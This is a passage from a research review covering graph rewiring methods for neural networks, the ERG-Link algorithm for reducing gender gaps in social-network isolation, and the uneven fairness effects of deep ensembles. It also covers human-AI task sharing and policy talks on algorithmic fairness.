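It is unclear how many of these methods outperform DiffWire. *FoSR* describes its results as "very competitive" with DiffWire's published ones, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. DiffWire changes the neural network itself, while FoSR changes the graph before training. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (Attali, Pernelle and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 methods, including DiffWire and five others that rewire during training. It recommends comparing any new method with random rewiring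 and with a model that ignores the links. The main DiffWire tests include neither comparison.

### Arnaiz-Rodríguez revisits the premise

Arnaiz-Rodríguez has since worked with Federico Errica of NEC Laboratories Europe to question some of the ideas behind this research, including his own. *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025), accepted at ICLR 2026, challenges nine common beliefs about graph neural networks, mostly with small counterexamples.

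Their main argument is that the term "oversquashing" is used for two different problems. A topological bottleneck is a property of the graph, such as a single link between two communities. A computational bottleneck arises when a neural network has to compress too many messages into one node's list. A grid has no topological bottleneck, but it can have a computational one because the number of messages grows quickly with each layer. A node with very many links can have a computational bottleneck after just one layer.

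Improving a graph's connectivity can worsen the computational bottleneck. On the path a–b–c, two layers bring three messages to node a: one from b in the first layer, then one each from a and c by way of b. Adding the link a–c raises the count to six, even though it lowers every effective resistance. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica cite DiffWire among the papers that assume a better-connected graph will improve predictions, and they warn that rewiring may worsen the computational bottleneck if the number of layers stays the same. The warning applies mainly to methods that add links. DiffWire's layers only re-weight existing links, so they don't increase the number of messages.

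The paper also disputes that oversmoothing is inevitable or that it explains why deep networks lose accuracy. In an experiment on Cora with 50 random starts, one type of network showed no collapse, and doubling the weights reversed the trend in several others. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica advise researchers to stop using the word "oversquashing" and to build separate tests for each kind of bottleneck. Their critique weakens the original explanation for DiffWire's success but doesn't change its accuracy figures.

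### From accuracy to fairness

The DiffWire paper tests accuracy, not fairness. Three of its datasets are social networks, but none of its experiments compares social groups, and it leaves real-world applications to future work. The connection to fairness came in a three-hour tutorial at the same conference, which more than 70 people attended, according to *Tutorial on Graph Rewiring* (Arnaiz, Escolano and colleagues, 2022).

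The slides *Graph Rewiring* (Arnaiz Rodríguez, Escolano and colleagues, 2022) review other researchers' fairness methods. FairDrop, for example, randomly removes links during training, more often within social groups than between them. MaxFair adds links so that information spreads more evenly between groups. The slides call for common benchmarks and for definitions of fairness that go beyond how often a model predicts links within and between groups. *Structural Group Unfairness* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Curto and Oliver, 2023) proposed such definitions.

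### Three measures of a group's position

The paper concerns social capital, the benefits that people get from their connections. It assumes that everybody in a network has unique information and that access to each person is equally valuable. From effective resistance, it derives three measures for a group:

- **Isolation** is the sum of a person's resistances to everyone in the network, averaged over the group. Lower is better.
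- **Diameter** is a person's resistance to the hardest-to-reach member of the network, averaged over the group. Lower is better.
- **Control** is the sum of a person's resistances to direct contacts only, averaged over the group. It is high for people who connect otherwise separate parts of the network.

The disparity in each measure is the largest difference between any two groups. The paper calls these disparities structural group unfairness. Suppose that on the path, c forms one group, and a and b form the other.

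| Measure | c | a and b | Both groups after adding a–c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 3 | 2.5 | 4/3 |
| Diameter | 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Control | 1 | 1.5 | 4/3 |

Node c has resistances of 1 and 2, so its isolation is 3. Node a's isolation is also 3 and node b's is 2, so their average is 2.5. All three disparities start at 0.5, and the new link reduces them to zero.

Isolation and diameter improve for both groups, and a new link can never make them worse because it never increases the resistance between any two nodes. Average control over the whole network depends only on the number of nodes, so it stays at 4/3. The control of node b, which used to be the only connection between a and c, drops from 2 to 4/3. The paper's claim that the method improves social capital for every group therefore holds for isolation and diameter but cannot hold for control.

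### How ERG-Link chooses links

ERG-Link, short for Effective Resistance Group Link, is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it makes the best-looking choice at each step without planning ahead. It works as follows:

1. Compute each group's isolation and select the most isolated group.
2. Compute the effective resistance between every pair of nodes.
3. Among pairs without a link, where at least one node belongs to the selected group, link the pair with the highest resistance.
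4. Update the resistances and repeat from step 3 until the budget of new links runs out.

On the path, c is the more isolated group and a–c is the only missing link, so the algorithm adds that link. The algorithm selects the group only once, so with a large enough budget it could keep favoring that group after another had become more isolated.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Curto and Oliver state that linking the pair with the highest resistance improves the flow of information the most, but this is not always true. A link between two large communities that are far apart can reduce total resistance more than a link to one person who is slightly farther away, because it shortens the distance for many more pairs.

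### Tests on three social networks

The researchers tested ERG-Link on three friendship networks, with gender as the protected attribute. The Facebook dataset has 1,034 users and 26,749 links. UNC28 is a 2005 snapshot of Facebook at the University of North Carolina, with 3,985 users and 65,287 links. The Google+ dataset has 3,508 users and 253,930 links. Women were more isolated than men in all three networks, and the gap was largest on Google+, where isolation was 564.1 for women and 287.7 for men.

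The algorithm added 50 links to the Facebook network, an increase of about 0.2%, and 5,000 each to UNC28 and Google+, increases of about 8% and 2%. The researchers compared it with random links, SDRF, FoSR and two variants of ERG-Link that replace effective resistance with another distance. One uses DeepWalk, which learns positions for nodes from random walks. The other uses cosine similarity, which here measures how much two people's contacts overlap. The table shows the isolation disparity.

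| Method | Facebook | UNC28 | Google+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 41.6 | 22.4 | 276.4 |
| Random links | 38.7 | 19.8 | 129.4 |
| SDRF | 41.6 | 22.2 | 276.1 |
| FoSR | 34.5 | 19.7 | 240.7 |
| DeepWalk variant | 36.3 | 22.2 | 274.1 |
| Cosine variant | 28.7 | 19.1 | 86.8 |
| ERG-Link | 10.3 | 8.8 | 37.1 |

ERG-Link reduced the isolation disparity by 75%, 61% and 87% on the three networks. It also had the lowest diameter and control disparities on every network, though on Facebook the control disparity fell only from 0.107 to 0.098. In a further test, the researchers linked the closest unlinked pairs, much as friend recommendations do, instead of the most distant ones. The isolation disparity stayed almost the same on all three networks.

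Some of ERG-Link's lead comes from the design of the test. The researchers judged every method by effective resistance, which ERG-Link also uses to choose links, while SDRF and FoSR were designed for other goals and don't use gender. Adding links at random was enough to cut the Google+ disparity by more than half. The paper doesn't include a fairer baseline that adds random links only to women.

A simpler rule might also work: a platform could suggest a second contact to people who have only one, without computing any resistances. A person with a single link has a resistance of at least 1 to everyone else, which on Google+ adds up to an isolation of more than 3,500. If the share of such people were about 8 percentage points higher among women than among men, that alone could produce the whole gap of 276, and the rule could close much of it. The researchers did not test this either.

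### Targeting groups, and effects on people

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Curto and Oliver respond to the objection that choosing links by gender is itself discriminatory. They argue that ERG-Link identifies whichever group is disadvantaged in the network, rather than favoring one chosen in advance, and that the new links benefit the whole community. They describe this as a mix of two ideas of justice, giving priority to the worst-off group while improving everyone's position.

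The reply is only partly convincing. The algorithm would help men if men were more isolated, and nobody ends up farther from anyone else. But the platform must still know each user's gender and use it to decide who gets new links. An isolated man gets a new link only if the algorithm pairs him with a woman. The researchers also suggest that ERG-Link could help large platforms comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to offer a recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling, but selecting people by gender might itself count as profiling.

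The tests also treat gender as binary, although the measures allow more than two values. All three networks are old, and Google has since closed Google+ to consumers.

In the experiment, the researchers assume that people accept every suggested link and share information through it. But ERG-Link suggests links between the people who are farthest apart, who may have little in common and little reason to connect. The researchers propose mixing these suggestions with ordinary ones between people who are already close, but they did not test how many users would accept either kind. They also did not measure whether better-connected women heard about more jobs or benefited from the new links in other ways. They report talks with community organizations about a project with newly arrived refugees, for whom information and local contacts are especially important.

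## Uneven gains from model ensembles, and decisions made with people

ERG-Link brought everybody in a network closer together and narrowed the gap between women and men. But an improvement for everybody can also widen a gap, as Schweighofer and colleagues found when they studied deep ensembles, a common way to make neural networks more accurate.

### Why some groups gain more from averaging

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, usually with the same data and design. Only the random choices in training differ, such as the starting weights. For each new case, the ensemble predicts the label with the higher average probability across the networks.

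A majority vote is easier to calculate. Suppose three networks vote, and each is wrong in 30% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If the three networks always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. If the errors are instead independent for group A and identical for group B, each network has an error rate of 30% in both groups, but the ensemble has an error rate of 21.6% in group A and 30% in group B. Neither group is worse off, but there is now a gap of 8.4 points between them.

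This simplifies the study's method, which averages the networks' probabilities and so also takes account of how confident each network is. If three networks give the positive label probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, two of them would vote negative, but the average is 0.6, so the ensemble predicts positive. With either method, combining the networks helps only where they differ. Schweighofer and colleagues call the uneven improvement the "disparate benefits effect".

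### Fifteen tests on faces and X-rays

The researchers trained 1,000 networks and grouped them into ensembles of ten, with five ensembles for every combination of five network designs and four prediction tasks. Three of the tasks were to predict age, gender or race from the photographs in FairFace. The fourth was to predict whether a chest X-ray in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images, showed no abnormality.

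The researchers tested the face networks on FairFace and on UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 photographs from other sources. When the networks predicted one of three attributes, the other two served as protected attributes, which gave six tests per face dataset. They ran three more tests on CheXpert, for age, gender and race.

The table compares ensembles of ten networks, built with a design called ResNet50, with their average member in eight of the 15 tests. Performance means accuracy for faces and AUROC for X-rays. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

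| Dataset, prediction and protected attribute | Performance | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age by gender | +0.022 | +0.022 | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| FairFace, age by race | +0.022 | +0.009 | +0.012 | +0.007 |
| FairFace, gender by age | +0.014 | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.004 |
| FairFace, race by age | +0.015 | −0.004 | +0.005 | −0.001 |
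| UTKFace, age by gender | +0.015 | +0.017 | +0.015 | +0.012 |
| UTKFace, race by age | +0.021 | +0.013 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| CheXpert, by age | +0.005 | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.003 |
| CheXpert, by race | +0.005 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Performance improved in all 15 tests, and accuracy rose for both groups each time. The gaps widened in some tests and narrowed in others, though the largest changes were all increases. On CheXpert, both the changes in the gaps and the gain in performance were small.

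The biggest change came when the networks predicted age and the researchers compared men with women. The ensemble correctly identified more of the positive cases among men, but no more among women. It also produced fewer false positives in both groups, especially among women, whose rate was already lower. Both changes widened the differences between the groups.

These increases are modest next to the existing gaps. The average single network had a statistical parity gap of 0.173 in this test, and the ensemble made it about an eighth larger. The effect appeared mainly where single networks already had gaps above 0.05. It was stronger with larger networks and broadly similar across the five designs. Adding the second network caused most of the change, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping the ensemble small.

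One appendix table gives slightly lower figures for the same ensembles, with accuracy rising by 0.018 and the statistical parity gap by 0.017. The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

Part of the increase in the statistical parity gap probably comes from unequal base rates. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the groups in FairFace have equal base rates, but their results imply that the positive age label is more common among men. If base rates were equal, the statistical parity gap would be a weighted average of the differences in true and false positive rates. Those differences were 0.153 and about 0.073 for single networks, so their average couldn't reach the gap of 0.173. When base rates differ, as in the loan example, a more accurate model has a larger statistical parity gap even if its errors fall evenly. This would account for about 0.005 of the 0.022 increase. The equal opportunity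 gap doesn't depend on base rates in this way, so it is better evidence of uneven benefits.

### Disagreement between the networks

To explain the effect, the researchers measured how much the networks in an ensemble differ on each group, which they call predictive diversity. For each test case, they calculated

diversity = log(average probability of the correct label) − average of log(probability of the correct label)

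and then averaged over the group. If two networks both give the correct label a probability of 0.7, the diversity is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but the diversity is about 0.043.

In the examples that Schweighofer and colleagues highlight, diversity differed greatly between groups in tests with a clear disparate benefits effect, and only slightly in tests without it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the diversity formula already measures improvement by comparing the ensemble's score with the average network's score on a logarithmic scale. A group with higher diversity therefore gains more from averaging by definition, at least on that scale. The results also show that this gain tends to appear in the fairness gaps.

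Schweighofer and colleagues test the cause more directly in two controlled experiments, training networks to tell T-shirts from shirts in small pictures. In the first experiment, each example in the first group had the same picture twice, and each example in the second had two different pictures of the same type of garment. Networks can learn to rely on either picture in the second group, so they should differ more from each other there. Combining them into an ensemble improved performance on the second group and barely changed it on the first, and the equal opportunity gap grew from 0.080 to 0.133.

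In the second experiment, the disadvantaged group had one picture and a patch of random noise. The advantaged group had one picture and a blend of noise with a second picture. The researchers varied the second picture's share of the blend.

| Second picture's share | Change in accuracy | Equal opportunity gap, single networks | Equal opportunity gap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.005 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
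| 0.2 | +0.017 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | +0.025 | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| 1 | +0.030 | 0.079 | 0.133 |

The ensemble widened the gap more when the networks received more of the second picture. But the second picture also gives the networks more information about the advantaged group, so the gap grows even for single networks. The experiments show that this kind of difference between groups produces the effect, but they don't fully separate the role of diversity from that of information.

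### Group-specific thresholds

Retraining ten networks takes a lot of computation, so the researchers looked for a correction that works on a finished ensemble. They first tried giving some networks more weight than others, but neither choosing the weights on validation data nor favoring the fairer networks reliably helped.

The post-processing method of Hardt and co-authors worked better. It replaces the usual cut-off of 0.5 with a separate threshold for each group:

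1. Run the ensemble on validation data for which the correct labels and the groups are known.
2. For each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold.
3. Among the pairs of thresholds that keep the chosen gap below a target, pick the most accurate pair.
4. Apply each group's threshold to new cases.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because moving one threshold changes both rates. The method may then need to randomize between two thresholds for some cases. Unlike FairShap, it requires each person's group at the time of the decision.

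The table gives results for age prediction on FairFace, with gender as the protected attribute. Each gap has its own correction, and accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 0.173 (0.794) | 0.153 (0.794) | 0.113 (0.794) |
| Ensemble, uncorrected | 0.194 (0.816) | 0.171 (0.816) | 0.129 (0.816) |
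| Ensemble, target set to single networks' gap | 0.176 (0.818) | 0.157 (0.818) | 0.114 (0.818) |
| Ensemble, target 0.05 | 0.057 (0.818) | 0.067 (0.815) | 0.062 (0.816) |
| Single networks, target 0.05 | 0.056 (0.789) | 0.055 (0.792) | 0.054 (0.793) |

The correction removed most of each gap with almost no loss of accuracy. It did much more than undo the effect of averaging, since the corrected ensemble was much fairer than the uncorrected single networks. After the same correction, the single networks had gaps similar to the ensemble's or slightly smaller, but they were less accurate.

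Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the ensemble's advantage to better calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.7 turn out to be positive. For single networks, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy, and the best one varied from run to run. The ensembles had clear and consistent best thresholds for each group.

The thresholds worked less well on new kinds of data. When the researchers chose them on FairFace and applied them to UTKFace, the statistical parity gap for age by gender fell only from 0.313 to 0.211, well above the target of 0.05. A hospital or company that uses this method would need recent, labelled data from the people it serves.

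The correction can also widen a gap that is already small. For gender prediction on FairFace with race as the protected attribute, the ensemble's equalized odds gap rose from 0.004 to 0.032 after correction with a target of 0.05, because the method allows any gap below the target. Developers should therefore measure the gap before deciding to use the method.

### Studies that found narrower gaps

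*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), the study's main predecessor, by Wei-Yin Ko and co-authors, was more optimistic. It found that adding networks improved accuracy more for minority groups than for majority groups, and concluded that fairness emerges naturally from ensembling. But in most of its experiments, the "groups" were the labels that the networks predicted best and worst, not groups of people. An ensemble can improve accuracy on a difficult label while still improving it more for men than for women.

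In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) tested whether the optimistic result also holds for protected attributes. Sara Hooker also co-wrote the earlier paper. The team trained 20 networks for each setting and compared accuracy for men and women. In one simulation, women made up 80% of the training data, but 40% of their labels were wrong. The ensemble raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and reduced the gap between men and women from 1.9 points to almost zero.

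They found a similar pattern when they predicted hair color on CelebA. Men, the harder group to classify, gained 1.5 points and women gained 0.7. On CheXpert, where the task was to detect lung opacity, women started behind but gained enough to overtake men. The gap was smallest with three networks and then grew again in women's favor, so a larger ensemble was not always fairer, even in this study.

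The two studies' conclusions are easier to reconcile than they appear. Claucich and colleagues measured differences in accuracy, which can be small even when a model makes different types of error for each group. For example, suppose half the men and half the women are positive cases. A model with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 for men, and rates of 0.7 and 0.1 for women, is 80% accurate for both groups but has an equal opportunity gap of 0.20. The studies also used different prediction tasks, and Claucich and colleagues varied the share of men and women in the training data and highlighted mixes that gave small gaps.

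Their results therefore neither refute nor replicate those of Schweighofer and colleagues. An ensemble narrows the gap between groups if the group that is behind gains more and widens it if the group that is ahead gains more, so developers have to check which happens in their own system. Both studies used image networks of similar types, so neither shows what happens with language models. Schweighofer and colleagues also leave open whether the effect persists if the developer has already corrected the individual networks, for example with re-weighted data.

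### Beauty filters and attractiveness

The institute has also studied bias connected with appearance. Oliver summarizes several of these studies in the conference slides *On Human and Algorithmic Biases*. In one, researchers applied eight popular beauty filters to FairFace photographs and found that two race classifiers were more likely to label the filtered faces as white. In a survey of human bias, 2,748 people rated photographs of 462 individuals with and without a filter, and judged the same individuals to be more intelligent and trustworthy with it. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), by Aditya Gulati and co-authors, has since examined the same question in AI models that process both text and images.

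### Dividing decisions between people and algorithms

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* concerns decisions that a person and an algorithm share, unlike the studies so far, in which a model makes every decision. A matching task involves assigning people to a limited number of places, such as patients to appointments. Complementarity means that the person and the algorithm together do better than either would alone. ELLIS Alicante lists the paper as a talk at a September 2025 workshop on human–machine decision-making.

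A common way to divide the work is to let the algorithm decide the cases it is most confident about and leave the rest to a person. In an invented example, an algorithm is right in 90% of 60 easy cases and 50% of 40 hard ones, and a person is right in 75% of both. Alone, the algorithm gets 74 of the 100 cases right and the person gets 75. If the algorithm takes the easy cases and the person takes the hard ones, together they get 84 right.

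Improving decisions overall, which is the paper's goal, does not guarantee a smaller gap between groups. Suppose the 100 cases come from two groups of 50, with 40 easy cases in group A and 20 in group B. The shared system is right in 87% of group A's cases and 81% of group B's, while the person alone would have been right in 75% of both. As with ensembles, both groups gain but a gap appears, so a fairness test would have to measure accuracy separately for each group.

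### Labor law, the European Parliament and VioGén

Arnaiz-Rodríguez's legal work includes two articles with Losada-Carreño, published in employment-law journals in late 2024. *Intersection of reliable AI with Labor Law* uses a three-part classification to connect technical and legal ideas. *Studying Causality in Algorithmic Decision Making* covers the use of AI in business. Causality matters in discrimination cases because a fairness gap shows that a system's results differ between groups, but not why.

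The work on public policy consists of talks, not research findings. In *Societal Challenges of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2023) explained fairness measures and correction methods to members of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee when they visited Alicante in February 2023. The talk also covered gaps in existing regulation and the difficulty engineers and regulators have understanding each other. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time, but there is no evidence that the talk changed the law.

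In *Algorithmic Fairness in High-Stakes AI Systems*, a seminar in Pamplona in December 2025, Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2025) used VioGén as a case study. Spanish police use this system to assess the risk of further gender-based violence. The seminar covered the system's transparency, how it scores risk, whether it could amplify bias and how public bodies should oversee it. The case study was a teaching example rather than a published audit, so it doesn't establish whether VioGén treats groups of women differently.

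Such an audit would be difficult because the system's scores can affect the outcomes it predicts. If police protect a woman whom VioGén rates as high-risk and nobody attacks her, the rating looks like a false positive, even though the protection may have prevented an attack.
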